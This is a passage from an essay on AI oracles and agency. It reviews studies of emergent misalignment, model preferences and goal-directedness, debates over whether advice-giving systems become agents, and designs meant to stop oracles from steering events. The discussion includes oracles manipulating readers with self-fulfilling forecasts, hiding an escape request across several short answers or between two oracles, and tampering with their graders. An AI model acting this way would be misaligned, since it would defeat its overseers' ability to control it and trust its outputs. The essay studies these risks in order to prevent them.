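Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. The nearer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 combinations of model and data. Models instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Li and colleagues also cut the misalignment rate by about half, on average, by changing only the format of the training examples, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code. A wholesale change of character shouldn't depend so much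 on format. These results are compatible with features that influence behaviour, but they make it harder to explain the misalignment by saying that the model has become a villain.

Pre-training text about AI may also affect a model's alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models pre-trained under four conditions, each with different text about AI. The models given extra text about well-behaved AI and those trained with discussion of AI filtered out had the lowest initial rates of misalignment, but all four still became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful documents written by people didn't reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did, which is somewhat reassuring for an oracle that learns from an archive.

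The simulator reading, if right, removes the worry that a base model has a lasting goal of its own, but the model's answers can still be harmful. Suppose a town asks a base model to complete an official statement about petrol supplies. Real officials often try to prevent panic, so a faithful continuation might say there is plenty of fuel even if a shortage looks likely from the delivery records. The official in the text is trying to calm drivers, and real drivers will read the statement. The town has therefore received a manipulative answer, even though training never rewarded the model for calming anyone.

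Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate the rule from the characters, because it rewards the model for what its character achieves. The simulator reading is therefore most useful for understanding base models and least useful for the agents that companies sell.

### Preferences over described worlds

The claim that an oracle has a utility function over world states sounds like something researchers could test by asking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ to allow for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model prefers x to y is:

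P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest model, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle that a money pump could exploit, compared with the quarter expected if it had chosen between each pair at random. The models also valued gambles at close to the average value of their possible results. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest model picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some preferences were ones that no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives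 for one Japanese life.

Many of the models were chatbots, so the study can't show how much of this came from pre-training, in which models learn to predict text, and how much from later training. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pre-training contributed heavily, because larger models had more similar preferences and had learned from overlapping text.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The models' choices most firmly establish that a utility function describes those choices, which is the weakest claim people make when they say an oracle has a utility function. There is some evidence for a stronger claim, since they could also read approximate utilities from the hidden states of larger models. This doesn't show whether a model uses those utilities to decide what else to write.

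Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They repeated the choice experiment on seven models and again found coherent preferences, which predicted new choices with 94 per cent accuracy. Then they asked each model to write entries for a competition, including essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, either one it had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared the entries.

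The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. The models could do better work, because urging them to try hard produced a win rate of 76.8 per cent and a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. A coherent ranking of outcomes therefore didn't lead these models to work harder for the outcomes they ranked highest.

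Another of Zhou and Ackerman's comparisons points the other way. When the sponsor promised to fund something plainly harmful, the entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes chosen, so the models may have learned to do poorly whenever harmful words appear, regardless of what the money would do. Either way, the quality of a chatbot's answer can depend on what the chatbot has read about the answer's effects, which matters to anyone who relies on one as an oracle.

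Other studies also find that a model's stated preferences poorly predict what it does. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain results, and found that preferences inferred from these choices described the models' actions much better than their stated preferences did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to standard questionnaires with play in strategic games. Three models split money about equally with a partner on the questionnaires, but in the games they gave less weight to the partner's payoff, and often almost none to the environment.

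### Effort towards a given goal

Preferences are only half of agency, since an agent must also act on them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a goal that someone has given it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

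In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is slightly wrong. Suppose that towers built from random choices average 15 cm and the model's towers average 15.9 cm. The researchers test separately how well the model can measure a single block, and calculate that it would reach 16.2 cm if it measured as carefully when building the tower. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. The score measures how much of its ability a model uses, so a weak model that does its best scores 1, higher than a strong model that doesn't.

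Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most scored below 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, generated text saying that it should probably take more measurements, then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about each one.

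These models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since trained far more capable agents, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method also measures only the pursuit of goals given in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, it can't detect a goal that a model acquired in training, and such a goal could lower the score by competing with the task. A score of 0.75 might therefore reflect either weak pursuit of the task or pursuit of a different goal.

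*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids with walls. From the internal activity, the researchers could recover a rough map of the grid, including the goal, and some of the moves the model was about to make. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of trials, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

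In the locked-door trials, the model appeared to want the key in order to reach the goal, but the other trials suggest that it also seeks keys for their own sake, or from habit. This resembles the maze example, in which a system might learn to seek red things instead of doors, and it shows why researchers need tests in which the possible goals would lead to different behavior. The result is weak evidence about a purely supervised oracle, because OpenAI had trained this model with reinforcement learning.

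### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these studies tests a capable, purely supervised model that could improve its score by changing the world. Krueger and colleagues gave very small learners that chance, but those learners knew nothing about the people or events they might influence. The base models in the other studies knew a lot about the world but had no chance to influence it. The agents of 2026 have both the knowledge and the chance, but they were trained with reinforcement learning as well, not by supervised learning alone.

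Such an experiment could follow the petrol forecaster example. Researchers would fine-tune a strong base model on past forecasting questions whose outcomes it could not have affected. They would then give it new questions, explain how readers react to published forecasts, and let real or simulated readers respond. They would score the forecasts but not train on the scores, because that would bring back the selection they wanted to exclude. With the earlier figures, a forecast of 0.20 would mean that the model ignores its readers, 0.80 that it aims to be accurate after they react, and 1.00 that it lowers its error by making a shortage more likely.

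The researchers could check whether the set-up can detect steering by testing a second copy of the model, trained by reinforcement learning on the outcomes. They would also have to rule out imitation, because a model that announces 1.00 might only be writing like an alarmist journalist. To do this, they could change the readers' reactions so that a forecast of 0 gave the lowest error. A model seeking a better score would then switch to forecasting 0, while one imitating the journalist would keep predicting shortages.

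## Does an oracle become part of an agent when people act on its answers?

An experiment like this could show whether an oracle has goals. Some people think an oracle's goals matter less than what users do with its answers. An oracle with no goals could still be part of a larger system that pursues them, and developers might abandon oracles because agents are more useful. Either outcome could be dangerous, but it wouldn't mean that the oracle itself has goals about the world.

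### An oracle and its operators

Suppose a health district wants to reduce malaria. Its officials list three actions they could take next year and ask an oracle how many cases to expect after each. They have agreed to carry out whichever action has the lowest estimate. Engineers trained the oracle on fixed labels, and it only reports its estimates.

| Action | Possible numbers of cases | Expected cases |
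|---|---|---|
| Hand out bed nets | 300 or 500, equally likely | 400 |
| Drain the ditches | 500 (80% likely) or 1,000 (20%) | 600 |
| Spray the lake with insecticide | 100 (90% likely) or 600 (10%) | 150 |

The officials spray the lake, and the insecticide also kills the fish that several villages depend on. The oracle's three estimates were as good as anyone could have made them, but they covered only malaria cases because nobody asked about fish.

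The officials' rule picks the action a with the highest value of:

Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome), where U = −(number of cases)

This is the formula for expected utility. The oracle supplies the probabilities, and the officials supply the utility function and do the spraying. Together they maximise expected utility, though the oracle doesn't prefer any of the actions. The combination also passes Kenton and colleagues' test, because if the mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide, the oracle would predict more cases after spraying and the officials would hand out nets instead.

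People often divide agency up like this. A public company exists to make money for its shareholders, but its board does much of the planning and its employees do the work.

A longer list of actions makes harm more likely. Suppose that one possible action in 10,000 would nearly eliminate malaria by some disastrous means. A random list of three has a 0.03 per cent chance of including such an action. If the officials have a computer generate 100,000 candidates at random, the chance is:

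1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

The disastrous action will then probably rank first, because the officials sort the list by malaria cases alone. They could also skip the list and ask the oracle which of all possible actions would lead to the fewest cases. The oracle would then search for actions as well as predict their results.

### Does acting on advice make the adviser an agent?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals, but accepts that people could turn it into an agent. They would ask it what to do to achieve some goal, do it, report what happened, and ask again. In 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described language-model agents as working in much the same loop. The paper regards turning Scientist AI into an agent as misuse, and suggests technical safeguards,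 security and regulation to prevent it.

Commenters on the summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* disagreed about whether even this much is needed to make an agent. One thought that anyone who runs the experiments the system suggests, or acts on its advice in any way, is dealing with an agent. Another replied that whether a model is an agent must depend on how developers train it, not on how people use it. A third suggested that the model might not be an agent by itself, but that it forms one together with the way people use it, which describes the malaria district fairly well.

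The defender of oracles then argued more precisely that powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent them. An agent's outputs therefore have to change when people plan to respond differently. An oracle, the defender said, chooses its answers by something like their truth, which doesn't depend on how people respond.

The malaria district provides a test of this. Suppose the officials secretly decide to choose the action with the most expected cases, and the oracle finds out. An oracle that reports its estimates will still answer 400, 600 and 150, and the officials will drain the ditches. An agent that wanted less malaria would instead give spraying the highest number, so that the officials sprayed the lake. The two systems give different answers only when the officials and the agent want different things.

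The commenter set aside self-fulfilling predictions, which are a large exception. The officials' questions avoid part of this problem because each specifies the action. But residents who hear that spraying will leave only 150 cases might stop using their own nets, and the number of cases would then depend on the oracle's answer.

The opposing claim, that a system becomes an agent when people act on its advice, is too broad. A captain who steers by a tide table reaches port more reliably than one who doesn't, and the captain and the table together may well count as an agent. But if that made the table an agent, every thermometer that a nurse reads before choosing a treatment would be one too, and the word "agent" would no longer distinguish systems that work around people's safeguards from systems that don't.

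The critics are more convincing when they argue that it takes little to build the larger agent. One pointed out that a program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player, without any change to the program, if someone always plays the move it grades highest. Raymond D added that people can easily build an agent out of an oracle by accident, wherever its outputs have consistent effects on the world, even without feedback. In the malaria district, three questions and a rule were enough to build one without feedback.

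A commenter also asked whether an oracle trained to tell the truth could still push the world in some direction when people use it in the obvious way, such as by asking what code to put in a robot and then putting that code in the robot. This case is harder than the malaria one, where the officials supplied the options and the oracle estimated a number for each. Many programs would make the robot work, so the oracle has to search for one and choose it by some standard other than truth.

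### Danger in the plan

In a 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a plan good enough to achieve something very hard is dangerous no matter who or what searched for it.

Ngo suggested an AI that writes down plans for people to read instead of carrying them out. Yudkowsky asked how it would select the plans. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a superintelligent AI sending DNA sequences for microscopic machines straight to a laboratory and people retyping those sequences into an email. He had long used the example of a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind, but anyone who followed its instructions would be in at least as much danger as from a superintelligence that wanted paperclips.

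Soares explained that the plan itself is dangerous because it can overcome attempts to stop it. Competitors, lawsuits and bad luck would ruin an ordinary plan for starting a company, so a plan that makes almost anyone who follows it rich must include ways to detect such problems and get back on course. He compared it to a laser that refocuses in fog and finds its way around mirrors. People who try to stop the plan or change its target are further obstacles of the same kind. Soares thought it very unnatural to ask for a plan that overcomes nearly every obstacle but gives way to these people.

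Yudkowsky also gave an example of a perfectly safe planner, a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The program is both safe and useless because it does none of the work of finding a plan. In his view, the danger grows with the difficulty of finding a plan that succeeds.

Ngo replied that a planner might work out what would achieve a goal in a situation that someone describes, or it might choose its words to achieve a goal in its real situation. Both require reasoning about how to reach goals, but he thought that only the planner that chooses its words for their effects has a goal itself. Yudkowsky agreed that a planner for hypothetical situations was a coherent idea and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he doubted that training would reliably produce one, and he pointed out that people could give it the real world as its hypothetical situation, perhaps by changing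 one line of code.

As with Karnofsky's program, whether that one line makes the planner an agent depends on whether it searches over actions the officials might take or over messages to them. If it searches over actions, its plan for the real district may be terrible, but it has no reason to trick anyone into adopting it.

Ngo also asked whether developers could train a planner to spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan, perhaps by allowing it to output only a short, general description. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to design microscopic machines would be lethal even if it spent only 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He added that an AI need not divide its thinking into the parts people like and the parts they don't.

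Ngo accepted that one could say little about how an arbitrarily capable AI works. But he also argued that people might get a great deal from systems only somewhat better than humans at science, and that such systems could have many weaknesses as agents. Evolution prepared humans for surviving and gaining power but did little to prepare them for research. An AI trained mainly on research questions could have the opposite strengths. For instance, it might never learn to keep a project going for a month if nothing in its training lasted more than a day.

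Yudkowsky doubted that abilities can be separated so neatly. He said a system that learns to drive red cars very well will be able to drive blue ones, even if it never trained on them. He also mentioned a language model that was trained on a few hundred tokens at a time but could handle about 4,000, as an example of an ability extending well beyond the training conditions.

In notes he wrote later that month, Ngo compared an AI trained only to answer questions with a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees are fairly intelligent but find science very hard, because they evolved for other things. He expected a human-level question-answerer to have similar difficulty acting in the world. Beth Barnes, another researcher, objected that predicting the world and influencing it probably have much more in common than chimpanzee life and science do. Her objection seems right for an oracle that answers questions about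 which actions will work, because answering them well requires most of the knowledge that an agent would use.

The two sides did agree on some points. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could plausibly become superhuman at proving formal theorems without being an agent. He also thought that an AI that only analyses data it had no part in producing might be less dangerous than one that runs experiments. But he didn't believe that systems this limited could do what he thought mattered, which was to stop other people from building a dangerous AI. Much of the argument was therefore about how hard the questions are that an oracle would have to answer to help with that task.

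Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a plan can be dangerous whatever produced it. Spraying the lake kills the fish whether the idea came from an oracle, an official or a time machine. But where a plan comes from affects how easily people can discover its flaws. If the officials ask what will happen to the fish, an oracle that reports its estimates will tell them, while an agent that wants the lake sprayed has a reason to lie. This is a considerable advantage, but it depends on somebody asking the right question, and a plan with thousands of steps that relies on unfamiliar technology could do harm that nobody thinks to ask about.

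### Why agents might replace tools

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that systems limited to giving information will lose out to agents even if they are safer. Part of the argument is economic. People are slow, and a process that waits for them can only become so fast. If people take up a share h of the total time, and an AI does the rest s times faster than before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

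1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a trader's approval takes half the time needed to make a trade, and an AI's work takes the other half. If the AI becomes a thousand times faster, the firm trades only 1.998 times as fast as before, and it can't reach twice its original speed however much the AI improves. Once the AI is that fast, a competitor that removes the human approval can trade hundreds of times faster than the firm.

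People may also stop improving the results. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later they mostly chose between moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

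Branwen gives the example of YouTube, which had recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next and then switched to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. He credited the method with accounting for the later effects of recommendations, which predictive models leave out, so that YouTube could "lead the users toward a different state". In the terms used earlier for gradients, the old system learned only from fit, and YouTube did better by rewarding influence too.

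Branwen doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, is still one. Drivers change the traffic by following its routes, and their phones report the change back to Google. Branwen assumes that Google also tests different versions on its users and keeps those that people use most. In that case the service as a whole is a "secret agent" with the goal of being used more, although that goal appears nowhere in the route calculation. As with the thermostat and its designers, the agent would be the program together with the company that keeps adjusting it. Krueger and colleagues found the same kind of effect when they selected learners by their results.

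The rest of the argument is about learning. A system that chooses its own data can learn far more from each observation than one that can't. Suppose researchers know that a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1,000 mg, and want to find that dose to within 1 mg. If they test random doses, they will need on the order of a thousand tests. If they choose each dose themselves, they can start at 500 mg, go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, which takes ten tests because 2^10 is 1,024.

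The same goes for choosing computations. Branwen lists networks that decide which parts of an input to focus on, how long to work on a hard problem, and what to look up in memory. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. Branwen also gives a proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can choose only to answer, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also covers only performance, and an agent with more options has more ways to do harm.

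This part of the argument uses "agent" very broadly. The halving procedure chooses its own data, yet it is a few lines of code with no goal concerning the drug's toxicity. Language models learn during pre-training which earlier words to concentrate on, but this doesn't change the text. Branwen gives good reasons to expect capable systems to control their own computations, but such control isn't a goal about the world. Choosing experiments is different because running them changes the world. Even then, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that predicted probabilities are enough to design good experiments, without a reinforcement learner.

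A commenter on the paper argued that if agency makes a system more capable for the same amount of computing power, developers who avoid agency will need more computing power to reach the same ability. That extra computing power might itself make agency more likely to emerge. The commenter didn't know whether the safer training method would still be safer overall, or whether anyone could work this out without experiments.

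### How the prediction has fared

The economic part of Branwen's prediction has held up well. About eleven years after Karnofsky's critique, two people looking back at it online disagreed about who had been right. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than supporters of tools expected but, to this person's surprise, remained extremely non-agentic. The other answered that developers were plainly heading towards agents, and promised to admit to having been very wrong if the best systems five years later were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people involved. By 2026, well before the five years were up, the leading developers were running their models as agents that could take such series of actions.

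Drexler had instead forecast that specialised tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency. Specialised tools remain common, but the most capable systems on sale are general models that people can run as agents.

The record on learning is more mixed. Branwen called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Current practice roughly matches this, since developers pre-train a model on existing text and then add reinforcement learning. The resulting agents are better than base models at many things, as Branwen expected. But during pre-training a system doesn't choose its data or affect the world, and pre-training still took AI much further than an argument for the superiority of agents would suggest.

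The success of agents is also weak evidence about what an oracle would be like. Companies deliberately built agents, by rewarding models for results and connecting them to tools, because customers wanted tasks done. An oracle trained only on fixed labels might have sold badly, but poor sales wouldn't have given it a goal.

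## Can an oracle be built so that it ignores its own effects?

An oracle will steer events only if its answers can change them and the change improves its score or serves some goal it has acquired. Designers of safe oracles try to remove one of these conditions. Some accept that the oracle is an agent and either design its rewards so that manipulation doesn't increase them, or limit it to so few possible answers that it can't manipulate anyone. Bengio's group wants to train a predictor that has no goals about the world.

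### An oracle that learns from unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke began with an oracle that would escape if escape paid. Its designers could make it safe by always switching it off before anyone read its answer, but it would then have no reason to give a good one. Their counterfactual oracle gets round this with occasional hidden tests. Most of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then shows people the answer. On a few randomly chosen occasions, it hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is:

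R = I × S(F, o)

Here S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise. Let S be the negative squared error, −(F − o)², and let U be the event that the answer goes unread. The expected reward is then:

E[R] = −P(U) × {Var(F | U) + (E[F | U] − o)²}

The occasions on which people read the answer have dropped out, because I is zero there. On the remaining occasions nobody reads it, so changing o can't change the average of F or its variance. The oracle controls only the squared term, which it reduces to zero by answering:

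o = E[F | U]

Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the petrol forecaster works this way and one forecast in 100 stays hidden. The chance of a shortage is 20 per cent if nobody reads the forecast, so a forecast of 0.2 has an expected reward of −0.01 × 0.16 = −0.0016. A forecast of 1, which had the lowest expected error when publication could cause a shortage, now has an expected reward of −0.01 × 0.80 = −0.008. The forecaster still maximises its score, but it has no reason to start a panic. (With this score it would rather people read its forecast, because zero is better than a negative reward. The random process therefore has to be beyond its influence.)

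The same method works for questions with several possible answers. The oracle names an outcome and states a probability o for it, then earns 2o − o² if that outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't. If the outcome's true probability is p, the best report is o = p, which earns p² on average. An outcome with a 50 per cent chance therefore earns 0.25 on average and one with a 30 per cent chance earns 0.09, so the oracle names the most likely outcome.

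### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became:

0.7 × (profit if unread) + 0.6 × forecast

A company that would have made 6, and for which the network forecast 6, therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

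The network had one hidden layer of 128 artificial neurons and learned only from the unread cases. Its error on those cases fell to zero, while its error on published forecasts stayed above zero. This was the intended result, because the network was predicting profits in a world where nobody had read its forecast. Once it did that perfectly, each published forecast was too low, and the company made 30 per cent more than predicted. If the engineers had repeatedly retrained the network on published cases, its forecast for the company in the example would have settled at 10.5. Publishing that forecast makes it true, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

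The experiment shows that the arithmetic works, but it is weak evidence about safety. None of the messages the network could send would have freed it, and it had no information about investors, so people on both sides of the debate would have expected the same result.

### When an unread answer is useful

In the earlier flood example, the dam operators need a forecast that assumes nobody will read it. It puts the chance of a flood at 60 per cent if nobody acts, which is a good reason to release water. This kind of forecast is less useful to a petrol company planning deliveries for the week after it is published. It gives a 20 per cent chance of a shortage, but publishing it raises that chance to 35 per cent.

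Questions about plans are even harder. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. Likewise, the malaria officials would sometimes have to spray the lake without seeing the oracle's estimate. They would be least willing to act without the estimate when a plan was drastic, which is when they would most need advice.

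Hiding answers is also slow. If the system hides one answer in 100, collecting a thousand scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. Hudson and Treutlein expect people who want a hidden answer to ask again in different words. If those people act on the second answer, the oracle has influenced the outcome used to score the hidden one. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the same question to a second oracle for a similar reason.

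### An oracle with a short list of answers

The other design from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. The designers write a list of answers they believe to be safe, perhaps only "yes" and "no", and the oracle picks one. They can instead allow all messages below a certain length if they think none that short could persuade anyone to release the oracle. The oracle may still have a goal of escaping, but it can't use its answers to ask for release.

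Its reward can depend on what happens after people act on its answer. Suppose the list contains n companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week. The reward could be:

(n − r) / (n − 1)

where r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. But investors may buy the shares the oracle names, so it has a reason to name whichever company will do best once named. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

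The oracle could also answer questions that have no obvious correct answer to score it against. For example, to find a promising research project, people could fund the one it picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They could even judge the results by their own impressions.

The oracle's reward must not carry over from one question to the next. Suppose the designers believe that any message of 5 bits, which allows 32 different answers, is safe. An oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions could spread a longer, dangerous message across several answers that each look harmless. Two oracles could do the same together. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, so engineers might ask each oracle for half of the answer. If the engineers can't check the first half until they have the second, the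 two halves could combine into a message that gets both oracles released. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring the first oracle and shutting it down before starting the second.

A short list of permitted answers limits the harm an oracle can do in a single answer, whatever goal it has. It can't guarantee that a trained system won't pursue goals beyond the point where its reward ends, and the learners studied by Krueger and colleagues were sometimes less short-sighted than their designers intended. Even a word on the safe list can be a dangerous answer to some questions, such as "yes" when the question is whether to release an engineered virus.

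### The same machine without an agent

So far, the counterfactual oracle has been described as an agent with a carefully designed reward. Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* instead describes the same system as a supervised learner that keeps learning while people use it. A random selection of their questions become training examples, whose answers are hidden and whose labels are produced independently. People read the answers to the other questions, but the model doesn't learn from them.

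People who disagree about whether oracles are agents can therefore recommend the same design. Those who expect an agent think the hidden cases remove its reason to manipulate anyone, while those who expect a plain predictor think the cases keep the labels independent of the answers, which makes the influence term in the gradient zero.

Random selection also makes training questions look like any others, because they are selected after the model has answered. A forecaster trained on a fixed archive of old weeks could learn to recognise them and behave differently in new ones. Christiano, who had proposed a similar scheme for systems that imitate people, regarded random selection as a formal guarantee that a learner's good behaviour on the selected questions would carry over to the rest, provided the learner could not predict the selection.

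That guarantee is more useful against repeated small manipulations than against a single decisive manipulation. If one answer in 100 stays hidden, a forecaster that regularly exaggerates will have a higher training loss. But if a model already had the goal of escaping and needed only one persuasive message, there would be a 99 per cent chance that people read it before training corrected the model.

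Dai called Armstrong and O'Rourke's conclusion that their designs are both safe and useful "wrong or misleading", and listed several remaining problems, one of which arises even if the oracle has no goals. Suppose the label for a forecast comes from an official record published a year later, and a hostile government will control that record by then. An accurate oracle predicts whatever the government will write, so the government could choose its entries to influence people reading the forecasts today. Dai also warned that an oracle that keeps learning may perform very badly while it adjusts to new conditions.

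### The grader is part of the world

Dai's version still relies on a grader, and Turner pointed out that the grader is a physical thing an oracle might tamper with. In Turner's view, making the grader hard to hack is like building a stronger box, since the engineers are still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt them.

Dai replied that a simple program comparing a protected answer with an independent label should leave much less room for tampering than human judges would. But the discussion led Dai to see that even a model with no wish to tamper with the grader might still try to change the label. The engineers want a model that gets as close to the label as it can while acting as if it can't influence the label, even if it can. Dai thought this was a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

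Turner's objection is strong if the oracle is searching for ways to affect its surroundings. If it only computes an estimate and stops, a security flaw in its grader gives it no opportunity, just as an extra board gave none to the workshop's solver. Once a model has begun to tamper, however, training offers little protection. If the tampering earned a perfect score, gradient descent would have no loss left to reduce, and the tampering would happen when nobody was reading the model's answers.

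### Oracles that predict one another

A counterfactual oracle ignores the effect of its own answer, but it still has to predict the effects of everyone else's answers. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build one and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will see its forecast, but accounts for people seeing the other oracle's.

The earlier bank example shows what can go wrong. The chance of a run was 0.15 + 0.7p when a newspaper published a forecast p. Now suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle, and depositors react to the average of whatever forecasts they see. When the first newspaper's forecast, a, stays hidden, depositors will almost always see the second newspaper's forecast, b. The best answers are therefore approximately:

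a = 0.15 + 0.7b

b = 0.15 + 0.7a

Both equations hold only if a and b are 0.5. A single counterfactual oracle would have forecast 0.15, but two of them, even without goals, arrive at the self-confirming forecast the design was supposed to avoid. If depositors panic at any forecast of 0.5 or above, as in the other bank example, the two oracles could settle on either 0.40 or 0.98.

A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the oracles could share their random numbers so that their answers go unread at the same time. Both would then forecast 0.15 again. But this works only if every influential forecaster does the same, and Hudson and Treutlein note that people can create self-fulfilling prophecies without machines, as asset bubbles show.

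One could also ask the oracle what would happen in a world where nobody could build an oracle. This would prevent oracles from predicting one another, but nobody can produce training labels from such a world, and it might be too different from ours. Its researchers might still do useful work on making AI safe, but it would be a poor guide to policies for delaying AI.

A more modest option is to have the oracle predict what would happen if a simple substitute made the forecast in its place. If the substitute always forecast 0.3, the oracle would put the chance of a bank run at 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36. Publishing 0.36 would raise the true chance to about 0.40, so the answer would still be slightly wrong, but the procedure doesn't search for a forecast that confirms itself.

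### Forecasters in competition

Hudson's joint scoring rules make forecasters compete, which removes the gain from manipulation while still letting people read all the forecasts. The rules apply to conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what would happen under each option a decision-maker might choose.

For example, a clinic can give a patient treatment A, which has a 60 per cent chance of a cure, or treatment B, which has a 5 per cent chance. It asks a forecaster about both and scores only the forecast for the treatment it gives. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.24 for A but 0.0475 for B, because B's failure is easy to predict. The forecaster can therefore improve its score by claiming that A has a 1 per cent chance of working. The clinic then chooses B and never finds out that the claim about A was false.

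Now let the clinic ask two forecasters and reward each one with:

(rival's error) − (own error)

No forecast has a lower expected error than an honest one, whichever treatment the clinic gives. So if its rival is honest, a forecaster can't expect to earn more than zero, and it can earn zero by being honest too. Steering the clinic towards B no longer helps, because it lowers both forecasters' expected errors by the same amount.

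Competition can also expose a lie. Suppose the rival says 1 per cent for A, the honest forecaster says 60 per cent, and the clinic acts on the more hopeful forecast. The rival's expected error is 0.24 + 0.59², or about 0.59, and the honest forecaster's is 0.24, so the honest forecaster scores about 0.35.

The argument assumes that the forecasters know the same things. A forecaster that knew much more than its rival about treatment B could still gain by steering the clinic towards that treatment. The argument also assumes that forecasts affect patients only through the choice of treatment, and that the forecasters care about this score.

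### A predictor with no goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* aims to prevent the goal from forming. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness. It defines a system as goal-directed if the system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. The paper's Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and very little room to act.

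The paper concedes that even a system that only answers questions may be viewed as an agent that affects its environment indirectly, because people act on its answers. It says this would be concerning if the system had any real-world goals, even one as harmless-sounding as long-term accuracy.

The paper proposes several safeguards. Besides training the system on fixed data, engineers would make sure that each question has only one correct probability, so that the system has no freedom to pick an answer for its effects. The probability of y given x is:

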